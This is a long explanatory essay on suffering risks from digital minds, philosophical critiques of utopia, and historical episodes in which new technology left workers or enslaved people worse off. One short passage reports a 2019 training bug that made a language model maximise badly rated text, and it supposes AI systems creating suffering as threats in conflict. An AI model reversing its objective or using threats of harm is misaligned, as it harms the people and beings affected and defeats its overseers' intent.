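The people who control the future may also care less about suffering than people do now. Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that groups that prioritize reducing suffering will sometimes have to pass up a chance to expand, so groups with other priorities may end up settling most of space. If reducing suffering comes to require very few resources, this disadvantage will be small, but even small disadvantages compound. If two groups start out equal and one grows by 1.1% a year while the other grows by 1%, the first will be 2.7 times as large as the second after a thousand years.

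Also, even when compassion requires little sacrifice, it helps only those whom people recognize as able to suffer. Baumann points out that philosophers and scientists failed to recognize animal sentience for thousands of years, and that there is no reliable test for sentience in systems very different from a brain.

### Can a computer suffer?

Much of Buhler's case depends on digital minds, and nobody knows whether they are possible. The usual argument that they are relies on computational functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in carrying out the right computations, whatever the hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that today's systems are sentient but gives three reasons to take the future possibility seriously. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) rejects all three. He objects that Birch doesn't adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica,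 and that functionalism assumes what is in dispute. On Crane's side of the argument, a simulated pain might hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A functionalist would answer that pain is more like arithmetic, where simulating a calculation means actually doing it.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) don't rule out artificial consciousness, but argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely in them. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, states flatly that AIs do not feel or suffer. He was criticizing Anthropic, which says it is unsure whether its model Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. These disagreements come from rival theories of consciousness, and no experiment has yet shown which is right, so confidence on either side seems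 premature.

If digital minds are possible, they need not suffer. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom imagine minds free of pain and disease and "bubbling over with happiness". Animals evolved to feel pain, but a designer could perhaps leave it out of a digital mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is unclear how hard this would be. Mass suffering among digital workers is unlikely by default if preventing it is very easy, but some owners may not make the effort if it is harder.

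### How many digital minds?

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, avoids the question of consciousness by counting systems with observable traits. These are consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. To be counted, a system needs several of these traits but not all, and a system with all five might still feel nothing.

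He then makes the estimate in two ways. In the first, he goes through possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists, game characters and office workers, and guesses how many people will adopt each. In the second, he projects the supply of AI chips. For the moderate version of this projection, he assumes that 0.01% of the computing power goes to digital minds, and measures that power against a small language model from 2023.

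| Year | Based on uses, median | Based on uses, top of the 95% range | Based on chips, moderate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion |

These estimates are informed guesses, and for 2030 the top of the range is almost 500 times the median. They also assume that people build digital minds mainly to serve human needs, that the global middle class keeps growing, and that no sudden breakthrough in AI disrupts the trends. Shiller expects computing power to be less of a limit than demand for machines that resemble persons. Many useful systems could work without a personality or lasting goals.

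Counting individuals also exaggerates how much experience there could be. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend runs for six hours a week. If that were true of all 253 million digital minds in the median estimate for 2035, only about 9 million would be running at any moment. Even if all of them suffered, they would be far fewer than the chickens alive today. There could be many more if people used spare computing power for large simulations or for millions of artificial researchers, because their numbers wouldn't depend on how many human customers there are. Shiller thinks such uses are unlikely to dominate, but they contribute most to his average across all scenarios.

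### How suffering could reach a cosmic scale

An s-risk involves far more suffering than that, enough to matter on the scale of the universe. Researchers divide these risks by cause.

- An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something else that people or machines want. The game characters who can suffer would be an example if there were enough of them. So would simulations of evolution that a civilization runs to find out what aliens might be like, if the simulated animals felt hunger and fear.
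- An agential s-risk is deliberate. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology is the simplest case, and Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, examines sadism as a cause. Two AI systems in conflict might also create suffering as a threat, although neither wanted it for its own sake.
- A natural s-risk needs nobody to cause it. Animals on billions of planets might be starving and eating one another, while civilizations that could help them never do.

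An agential s-risk could even result from an attempt to build an AI that reduces suffering. An AI indifferent to suffering has no reason to create it deliberately, but one designed to reduce suffering has to represent it and act on it, so a small error might reverse the goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a harmless case from 2019, when OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

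There are good reasons to think s-risks are improbable. Nobody has observed one, and most people and machines will have goals other than causing pain. Baumann replies that there are many separate ways for one to happen. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 26%. But the risks aren't independent, because several of the largest require digital minds and would all disappear if digital minds are impossible.

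### How much computation would have to suffer?

West told Buhler that a few plausible examples of useful suffering would not make the future bad on balance. He said most computation would have to be suffering for that to be true. Buhler answered that the essay had never claimed the future would be bad on balance, only that efficiency gives no reason to expect it to be good.

West's condition is also too strict. Suppose 99% of all computation, such as sorting a list, involves no feeling, while 0.6% produces suffering and 0.4% produces equally intense happiness. The balance is negative even though very little of the computation produces suffering. West could still hope that happiness will outweigh suffering, because people who want to create happiness may have a large influence and few people want to create misery. But that argument relies on people's motives rather than on efficiency.

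Total suffering could rise even if more efficient methods cause far less suffering per unit of energy. Brian Tomasik, whose 70% estimate about space colonization appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that life on planets uses only a tiny share of the energy that stars give off. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a civilization used all the Sun's light for computing, and each unit of energy produced a million times less suffering than it does on Earth now, total suffering would still be about two thousand times as high.

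The arithmetic doesn't show that anyone will build such a civilization, or that its computers could feel anything. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good or bad on balance. In its strong form, this ignorance would make preventing human extinction less cost-effective than giving to certain global health charities.

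## Can a utopian end state be reached?

People who hope technology will bring about utopia may have different societies in mind. A perfect society would have nothing left to improve, so any change would make it worse. A very good society could still have faults, as long as nearly everyone in it lived well. Others hope only for a society that keeps improving. Such a society might be grim today, and if each gain were smaller than the last, it might never become very good. The best-known critics of utopia argue mainly against perfection, which does not rule out the more modest hopes.

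### Values that conflict

In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address published in 1988, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called the idea of a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". People want liberty, equality, justice and mercy each for its own sake, but they can't have all of them in full, so every society gives up something that people have good reason to want. Complete liberty for the strong, for example, would let them destroy the weak. A judge who gives a thief the sentence he deserves cannot also let him off out of mercy.

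Technology can ease some of these conflicts between values. Berlin's *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), a 1994 speech published posthumously, gives the example of learning that you have an incurable disease, which makes you neither happier nor freer. Medicine could remove this conflict between knowledge and happiness by curing the disease. Abundance could soften the conflict between liberty and equality, because a government could feed the hungry without taking much from anyone. But technology can't remove the conflict between justice and mercy when a judge must either punish a thief or pardon him.

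In the same speech, Berlin blamed the belief in a perfect society for the mass killings of the 20th century. People who are sure they can reach paradise must think that any sacrifice is justified. Suppose a ruler expects paradise to hold ten billion people in each of the next thousand generations, or ten trillion lives. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting there then counts for as much as ten billion lives, so the ruler could kill a billion people and still think it was right. Berlin's claim is hard to prove as history, since Stalin and Mao also wanted power and many utopians have founded harmless communes, but it is convincing as a warning about this way of reasoning. Berlin recommended compromise instead, and he was sure that the 21st century would be better than his own.

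### Reform without a blueprint

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper criticized utopians who draw up a blueprint of the ideal society and then rebuild everything to match it. If a government changes its schools, farms and courts in a single year and the harvest then fails, it can't tell which change was to blame. It also needs so much power that people become afraid to tell it what has gone wrong. Because the work takes generations, later leaders may no longer want the society in the blueprint. Popper added in *Utopia and Violence* that science can't settle which ideal is right, so utopians who disagree are likely to end up using force.

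Popper preferred "piecemeal" reform, in which people choose a specific evil such as hunger, try a remedy, and correct it if it fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the open society he wanted as one whose people and institutions share the critical spirit of natural science. Child deaths fell largely through this kind of reform, one disease and one vaccine at a time. But trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can correct them, so it suits housing policy better than a weapon that could kill everyone or a decision that nobody can reverse.

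Robert Nozick offered another alternative in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought no single community could be best for a monk, a gambler and a physicist. His utopia is therefore a framework of many communities. Anyone may found one, leave one, or join one if its members agree. One community could abolish private property and another could require daily prayer, but none could hold its members by force. People would copy successful communities and leave failing ones, so nobody would need to know the ideal in advance.

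The right to leave protects only those who can use it. Some people may be unable to leave because they have no savings or because no other community will take them. A right to move to Earth would be useless to the Belters in *The Expanse*, whose bodies are adapted to low gravity. Children don't choose where they grow up. Farm animals can't leave at all, so a framework full of factory farms could still satisfy people's rights to join and leave.

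### Why a wonderful future could fall far short

Suppose that nearly everyone did get the life they wanted. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that this might still achieve only a small part of what is possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in that series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill define three terms:

- A *best feasible future* is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go.
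- A *eutopia*, or near-best future, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A *mostly-great future* has at least 50% of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure the value of possible futures, with extinction set at zero. A future has half the value of the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. They add that someone can rank a gamble as better and still think it wrong to take.

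Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on a restored Earth or beyond it, all of them free and wonderfully happy. War has ended, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would happily settle for this. But if it had only a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, an 11% chance of that best future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it isn't intuitively obvious that the common-sense utopia falls very far short of the best future, but they think it probably does.

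A society can do something terrible without noticing. Slavery and the subjection of women once seemed normal to most people, sometimes even to the victims. Opponents of abortion, socialists and environmentalists all think the present world contains a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about what it is. Digital minds could cause another. If people own them, the common-sense utopia might depend on billions of contented slaves. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values are uniquely important.

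Mistakes about happiness could be just as large. If a good life needs knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, a civilization that creates countless beings in constant bliss has wasted nearly all its resources. But a civilization of scholars and friends has also wasted resources if only pleasant experience matters, because it could have produced far more bliss. Often, no choice in such cases is acceptable under every reasonable moral view.

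### Multiplying the factors

A single mistake does far more damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors than if it is their average. Suppose there are five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fairness and the treatment of digital minds, and a society scores 80% on each. Its value is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33% of what was possible, although no single score looks bad. The society would need about 87% on every factor to be mostly great, and about 98% to be a eutopia. If it scored zero on one factor, the whole future would be worth nothing.

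Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a version in which each of the five scores is a random number between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If value were the average of the scores, a future scoring 80% on each would be worth 80%. Averaging seems more accurate for some goods, since a happy and free society with little variety is hardly worthless. The scores may not be independent either, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be fair in other ways. If all five random scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 1/6, or about 17%, which is more than five times its value when the scores are independent. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative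 one.

### Narrow and wide targets

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to its best one, and "easygoing" if many do. They find that most views are fussy, but for different reasons.

| How the view measures value | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to the resources used well, without limit | Most of the galaxies within reach, used in almost exactly the best way |
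| The value of the whole universe has an upper limit | Practically the same, because humanity can change only a tiny part of that value |
| The value humanity adds has an upper limit, and good and bad count separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| The value humanity adds has an upper limit, and bad is subtracted from good first | A large enough surplus of good over bad, which many futures could have |

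If value grows without limit as a society expands, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

The last two rows of the table look similar but give very different results. Suppose the upper limit on value is 1, a utopia around one star is worth 0.5, and an equally extreme hell around one star is worth −0.5. Suppose also that a civilization spans 10²² stars, all of them utopias except for one hell. If good and bad count separately, the good is worth nearly 1 and the bad −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5 and the future isn't mostly great. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the limit is applied, one star out of 10²² makes no noticeable difference, and the total stays near 1.

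The easygoing view also has an awkward consequence. If a future had a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to bring the total value to zero, adding a utopia around one more star would make that future mostly great. This is hard to believe, since the misery would be unchanged.

All of this assumes that any two futures can be ranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption, and Berlin gives a reason to doubt it. If there is no common measure for a gain in mercy and a loss of justice, there may be no best future, in which case "90% of its value" would be meaningless. People can also reject the view that value grows without limit, since few of us think a happy galaxy is a failure because there could have been 20 billion of them.

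### Would people aim for the best future?

Even a narrow target may be reachable. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, examines whether people would aim for the best future in the same way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to want the same utopia. Almost everyone agrees that health and wealth are good, but partly because both are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, those who want bliss and those who want achievement will start to want different worlds. Further thought may drive them apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get farther apart as they walk. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it, and if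 there isn't, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions.

Wealth may not make people much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with their own idea of a perfect life have little to offer each other. Trade also can't advance a moral view that nobody with power holds, which is one reason to worry if only a few people have power.

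Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats, and suffering counted a hundred times as much as happiness, the total value would be 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

MacAskill used to think that if humanity survives, the future would have less than 1% of its possible value. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. A future that falls this far short could still contain very little suffering, because a small, happy civilization that never leaves the solar system could have far less than 1% of the possible value. Someone who mainly wants to end suffering therefore has less reason to be disappointed by such a future than someone who wants to create as much happiness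 as possible.

### A universe of copies

Many theories of value have the strange implication that, if a civilization could copy minds, the best future would consist of as many copies as possible of whichever life produces the most wellbeing for the resources it uses. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, MacAskill rejects this and proposes that each near-duplicate of an experience adds less value than the one before. A varied world could then be better than a world of copies, even if each copy were slightly happier.

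According to the forum post *The Reified Referent*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. MacAskill replied that the variety improves the pattern of value in the world, even if it makes no individual better off. The post sides with Thornley and adds that valuing variety may encourage a wider range of experiences, including bad ones, which is a concern for anyone who cares more about suffering than happiness.

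The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the Saturation View for trying to calculate the best future at all. It draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that people find out which lives are good through "experiments in living", and on Popper's point that we can't know today what people will only discover tomorrow. This is a strong argument against starting to build the ideal now, but a weaker one against comparing futures, and the institute accepts that some would be much better than others.

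### Viatopia

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill proposes that humanity should aim for an intermediate state from which it could steer itself to a near-best future, even if no one yet knows what that future is. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help.

A viatopia might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. MacAskill calls this list provisional. A viatopia could take the form of the "long reflection" that he and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier, in which people would use a safe period to work out what a flourishing society is.

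A piecemeal reformer would want most of the same things, so it isn't obvious what the concept of viatopia adds. MacAskill answers that the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything, will raise many huge problems at once. People will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. A reformer who tackles the most urgent evil first may choose speed, while someone aiming for viatopia may prefer delay. But cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI could cure it, a five-year delay might mean 50 million deaths. The essay doesn't explain how to weigh those deaths against a better chance of a good future.

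Viatopia isn't neutral between moral views either. Someone who expects space colonization to spread suffering would rather rule it out permanently than keep it possible. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the new institutions. That stability may conflict with keeping options open if the institutions turn out to be flawed.

The most serious difficulty comes from MacAskill's own earlier work. If the target is narrow and reflection may lead people to diverging views, a rich, safe and thoughtful society could still miss it. It would be hard to tell whether such a society was on track without knowing more about the target. But safety and reflection would help people notice and correct many mistakes, which makes viatopia a more sensible aim than any blueprint.

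### When no effort is needed

A society might avoid all these mistakes and still leave its people with nothing worth doing, a problem Nick Bostrom examines in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Losing paid work is the easier part, because people could still keep fit, learn languages and raise children. Bostrom also imagines technology that makes these efforts unnecessary, such as a pill that keeps people fit, an implant that teaches them Greek, and a robot that cares for toddlers better than their parents do.

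Bostrom gives several reasons to think that life could still be good. People could enjoy great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. Other purposes depend on other people. If your friend wants you at her wedding, a robot can't go in your place. Chess offers some support for this view, since millions of people still play even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

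Some purposes would still disappear. Trying to cure cancer matters in a way golf doesn't, and no one could do that work in a world without cancer. This is a real loss, but it doesn't justify keeping cancer, because patients shouldn't have to suffer so that researchers have something important to do.

Boredom is a form of suffering if people want it to stop, but technology that controls moods could presumably prevent it. People's lives might then feel fine to them but seem trivial to us. Bostrom's problem is therefore a better argument against calling such a world perfect than against the hope of ending suffering.

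### Omelas

Ursula Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a joyful, peaceful city where a child is kept locked in a dirty cellar room, hungry, frightened and alone. The citizens know about the child, and they know that rescuing it would end the city's happiness. Most come to accept this. A few leave the city for good, which does not help the child.

Suppose that each of 10,000 citizens gains 10 units of happiness a year and the child suffers 20,000 units. If suffering and happiness count equally, the total is 100,000 − 20,000 = 80,000, and the city is good overall. Many people think suffering should count for more. MacAskill's own estimate, in a note in *Better Futures*, is roughly four to ten times as much. At four times, the total is still 20,000. At ten times, it is −100,000, but a city of 30,000 people would raise it to 100,000. However heavily we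 weight the child's suffering, the happiness of a large enough city outweighs it, unless we say that no amount of happiness could.

Some suffering-focused philosophers do say this about extreme suffering. They point out that the child gets nothing from the citizens' joy, which depends on the child's misery, so it is misleading to say the joy makes up for the pain.

Readers may also object to Omelas because they think it unjust that the citizens use the child. This objection can be separated from the view that happiness can't outweigh agony by changing the case. In the new version, the child has an agonizing disease that nobody caused and nobody can treat, and the city's happiness doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh agony may then call the city very good, while someone who denies this will still think it would have been better if neither the city nor the child had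 ever existed.

These views have different implications for whether a utopia must be free of suffering:

- If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, a utopia may contain some agony, though it would be better without it.
- If nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, a utopia must contain none, but people in it could still have headaches and grieve.
- If only suffering matters, a utopia must contain no suffering at all, and even then it would be no better than an empty planet. Only something as radical as David Pearce's redesign of the nervous system could achieve this with people still alive.

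One problem with the belief that nothing outweighs extreme suffering is where to draw the line. Most people would say that one person's torture is less bad than slightly milder torture for a thousand people. If this comparison is repeated enough times, with the pain a little milder and the victims a thousand times as numerous at each step, a vast number of headaches becomes worse than the original torture. Avoiding this conclusion means accepting that at some point a tiny difference in intensity matters more than any number of victims. The belief is also very demanding. It implies that a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people would be worse than no civilization at all if just one person in a billion, or a hundred people in total, lived in agony.

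Omelas is unusual because the city's happiness depends on the child's pain. In most real cases, relieving suffering would take little from anyone else. Morphine for the patients who now go without it would be cheap, and people on both sides of this dispute have reason to pay for it. They disagree when nobody can prevent all the suffering. If humanity could settle a new planet where a few of the inhabitants were bound to live in agony, those who think happiness can outweigh agony might favor settling it, while those who deny this would want it left empty.

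## When new technology left most people worse off, and when gains spread

In Omelas, a child suffers so that the citizens can be happy. New technology has sometimes divided benefits and harms in a similar way, at least for a few decades. Britain's early factories, American cotton, and the first effective HIV drugs all produced enormous benefits, but many of the people most affected by them waited a long time to share in those benefits or died before they could.

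### Britain's wage lag

The economic historian Robert Allen named this delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's factory towns in 1845. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared British workers' output with their real wages (wages adjusted for prices). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

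Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new inventions made workers more productive, but each worker needed a machine, a mill to put it in and a house nearby. In most trades, extra workers were a poor substitute for missing equipment, so owners of capital could charge a lot for it. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the mid-19th.

Workers on average saved nothing, so new capital had to come from the savings of capitalists and landlords. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their income and landlords 13.8%, which gives

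investment as a share of national income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share.

Investment was 6.7% of national income when profits and rents each made up about 20%. By 1840, profits had risen to roughly 40% and rents had fallen to 12.5%, so investment rose to about 9.6%. Around the middle of the century, the stock of capital caught up with what the inventions required, and wages then rose along with output. Population growth delayed this, because each additional worker needed equipment too. When Allen reran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared.

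Allen concludes that income had to shift towards owners, because otherwise nobody would have saved enough to put the inventions to use. The formula gives a reason to doubt this, since the profit share rose by about 20 percentage points but investment rose by only three, because owners saved just a fifth of their profits. In principle, a government could have taxed and invested those three points itself and left more of the rest to workers, but few workers could have voted for this, as fewer than one British man in ten had the vote before 1832.

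### How large was the lag?

Allen's 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's wage series. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, uses a different price index and finds much faster wage growth. Humphries and Weisdorf also find much faster growth in *Unreal wages?* (2018), using the pay of workers hired by the year. They argue that day wages understate incomes in this period. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts compares the estimates and corrects Allen's figure for the growth of output per worker from 46% to 39%.

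| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, workers' pay grew faster than their output. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth. Crafts, who doesn't side with Allen here, also sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series. So pay probably did lag behind output, but by less than Allen's headline figures suggest.

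Crafts's main objection is that the labour share hardly fell, even though living standards lagged behind output. Both can happen when the things workers make get cheaper and the things they buy don't. Suppose a worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings a yard, and gets 12 of the 20 shillings. A new machine doubles output to 20 yards, and competition halves the price. The cloth still sells for 20 shillings in total and the worker still gets 12, so the labour share is still 60%. The worker can now buy twice as much cloth, but can't buy any more bread if its price hasn't changed.

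Much of the gain in this example goes to whoever buys the cloth, and many of Britain's customers lived abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by almost half relative to the price of imports. Crafts also finds that profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords, whose share of national income dropped from 21.8% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860, while workers' share stayed about the same.

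Crafts adds that the population was growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820 if they had responded as they did in earlier centuries. They rose slightly instead, which was an achievement. Still, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was middle-aged before average pay began to rise steadily.

### The handloom weavers

Britain's cotton weavers did far worse than the average. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how machines first enriched the weavers and then ruined them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. People still wove by hand at home, so the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and in the last two decades of the century some earned as much as 40 shillings a week.

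Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The power loom came too late to explain the whole collapse, though it usually gets the blame. In 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 at handlooms. The trade was easy to learn and there were few better jobs, so the number of handloom weavers had risen by more than 50,000 since 1806. Competition among them probably pushed down their pay before machines replaced most of them, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left.

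Moving into a factory offered little escape. Owners preferred women and children, who were paid less and were easier to control. Owners also had an understanding with each other not to hire workers who had quit another mill nearby. For most of this period, workers had no legal right to bargain together. Real wages in the cotton factories barely rose between about 1820 and 1850, although cotton was among the most innovative industries in the world.

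Wage figures also leave out much of the suffering. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 toilets, or 215 people to each. Cholera and typhus spread through the growing cities. Conditions there may have kept getting worse until the 1850s, well after wages had started to rise.

### The cotton gin

British mills bought more and more of their cotton from the American South, where slaves grew it. According to *Cotton is King*, a chapter of an American history textbook, one person could remove the seeds from about a pound of cotton a day by hand, and from 50 pounds with a cotton gin. Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004) reports that Whitney, the gin's inventor, thought saving so much labour might help end slavery.

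A simplified example shows why the cotton gin increased demand for land and labour. Suppose a person can pick enough cotton in a day to yield 30 pounds of clean fibre. Without a gin, cleaning it takes another 30 days, so each day of work produces about one pound. With a gin, cleaning takes little more than half a day, so each day of work produces about 19 pounds. A planter who could sell all that cotton had good reason to want more land and more people to work it.

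If the pickers had been free, planters would have had to compete for them by offering higher wages. Instead, they competed by paying one another for slaves. Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* reports that the price of a slave roughly doubled between 1795 and 1805. The census figures in *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* show where slavery grew and where it died out.

| Slaves in | 1790 | 1820 | 1860 |
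|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 694,207 | 1,529,012 | 3,950,546 |
| Georgia | 29,264 | 149,656 | 462,198 |
| Alabama | none recorded | 47,449 | 435,080 |
| Connecticut | 2,648 | 97 | none recorded |

Congress banned the import of slaves in 1808, so most of the later growth in the slave population came from births. According to teaching notes from the City University of New York, about a million people were moved from the coastal states to the new cotton lands, which often meant selling them away from their families. By 1850, 1.8 million of the country's 3.2 million slaves were producing cotton.

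The population figures alone don't prove that the gin was responsible, because the number of slaves would probably have grown through births anyway. The gin would also have been worth much less without the British spinning machines that created the demand for cotton. The rise in prices and the movement of people into cotton states are better evidence. So is the contrast with the North, where states were abolishing slavery in the same decades. The National Archives says that work on the larger cotton plantations also became "more regimented and relentless". Few of the people who were slaves when Whitney invented the gin in 1793 lived to see slavery end in 1865.

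### New tasks and bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, 2024 Nobel laureates in economics, use both cases in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that workers share in the gains from technology only if it creates new tasks that make workers more useful and workers have enough power to claim part of the value they add.

The first condition depends on the difference between average output per worker and marginal output, which is what one more worker would add. In a mill that runs by itself with one watchman, output per worker is enormous, but a second watchman would add nothing, so the owner won't hire one. Employers base hiring and wages on marginal output. Automation can raise the average while lowering marginal output, unless the business expands enough to need more people for other jobs, as happened when cheap yarn created work for weavers.

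Acemoglu and Johnson think both conditions were met only after about 1850. Railways and engineering created jobs in design, repair and clerical work, while more men got the vote and trade unions won the right to negotiate. The cotton gin is the clearest evidence that the second condition matters. It made workers much more productive at the margin, but they gained nothing because they weren't free to leave.

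One of Noah Smith's objections in Noahpinion's *Book review* is that Acemoglu and Johnson's theory is too easy to fit to the facts afterwards. They count electricity and the telegraph as technologies that created tasks, but electric light also replaced candle makers and the telegraph replaced messengers. If the only sign that an invention created more tasks than it destroyed is that wages rose, the theory can't explain why they rose.

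Smith also points to China and Bangladesh, where wages rose quickly as the countries industrialized with later versions of the same textile machines. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that a factory job was a new task for someone leaving a farm, and that sewing clothes still takes many hands. But that answer implies that a machine's effect depends heavily on where and when people use it, which makes it hard to tell good inventions from bad ones in advance.

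A third objection is that British wages may have grown slowly simply because productivity did. Crafts puts productivity growth at a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770, which left little to share. This explains the national average well, but not the cotton industry, where pay fell while productivity soared.

Smith most strongly criticizes the book's proposal that society should steer inventors towards technology that helps workers. He finds no example in the book of a union or government that did so. He would rather let firms invent what they like, then raise workers' incomes through wage subsidies and stronger bargaining rights. These objections weaken the claim about new tasks more than the claim about bargaining power, which his own remedies partly rely on.

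CEPR, a left-leaning research centre in Washington, argues that ordinary people aren't the only ones who need political power to secure the gains from technology. For example, an inventor with a patent can charge a monopoly price only while a government stops others from making copies.

### What innovators keep

The strongest evidence that gains spread widely comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Most of the rest goes to customers through lower prices. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) adds estimates for major industries and again finds that innovators keep a tiny fraction.

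Nordhaus could not observe this share directly, so he inferred it from how profits and productivity moved together in American business between 1948 and 2001. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can hold its price above the new cost and keep the difference until competitors copy it. If firms kept most of the savings, profits should have jumped whenever productivity grew quickly, but they rose only a little. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the savings at first, and judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year.

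For example, suppose an invention saves $100 a year. The inventor gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. After 15 years, the inventor has received about $34 of the $1,500 saved, or a little over 2%.

The result may not hold for today's dominant technology companies. Nordhaus's data end before most of them became large, and customers find it hard to leave a platform that all their friends or suppliers use. If a firm kept 30% of the savings at first and lost only 5% of that share each year, it would collect about 21% of the savings over the same 15 years.

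But some of these companies give their users much more than they earn from them. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans in 2017 how much they would have to be paid to go without search engines for a year, and the median answer was about $17,500. Google's parent company took in roughly $200 in revenue per American user that year. People's answers to such questions are unreliable, but even if the true benefit were a tenth of the median answer, the company's revenue would be only about 11% of it.

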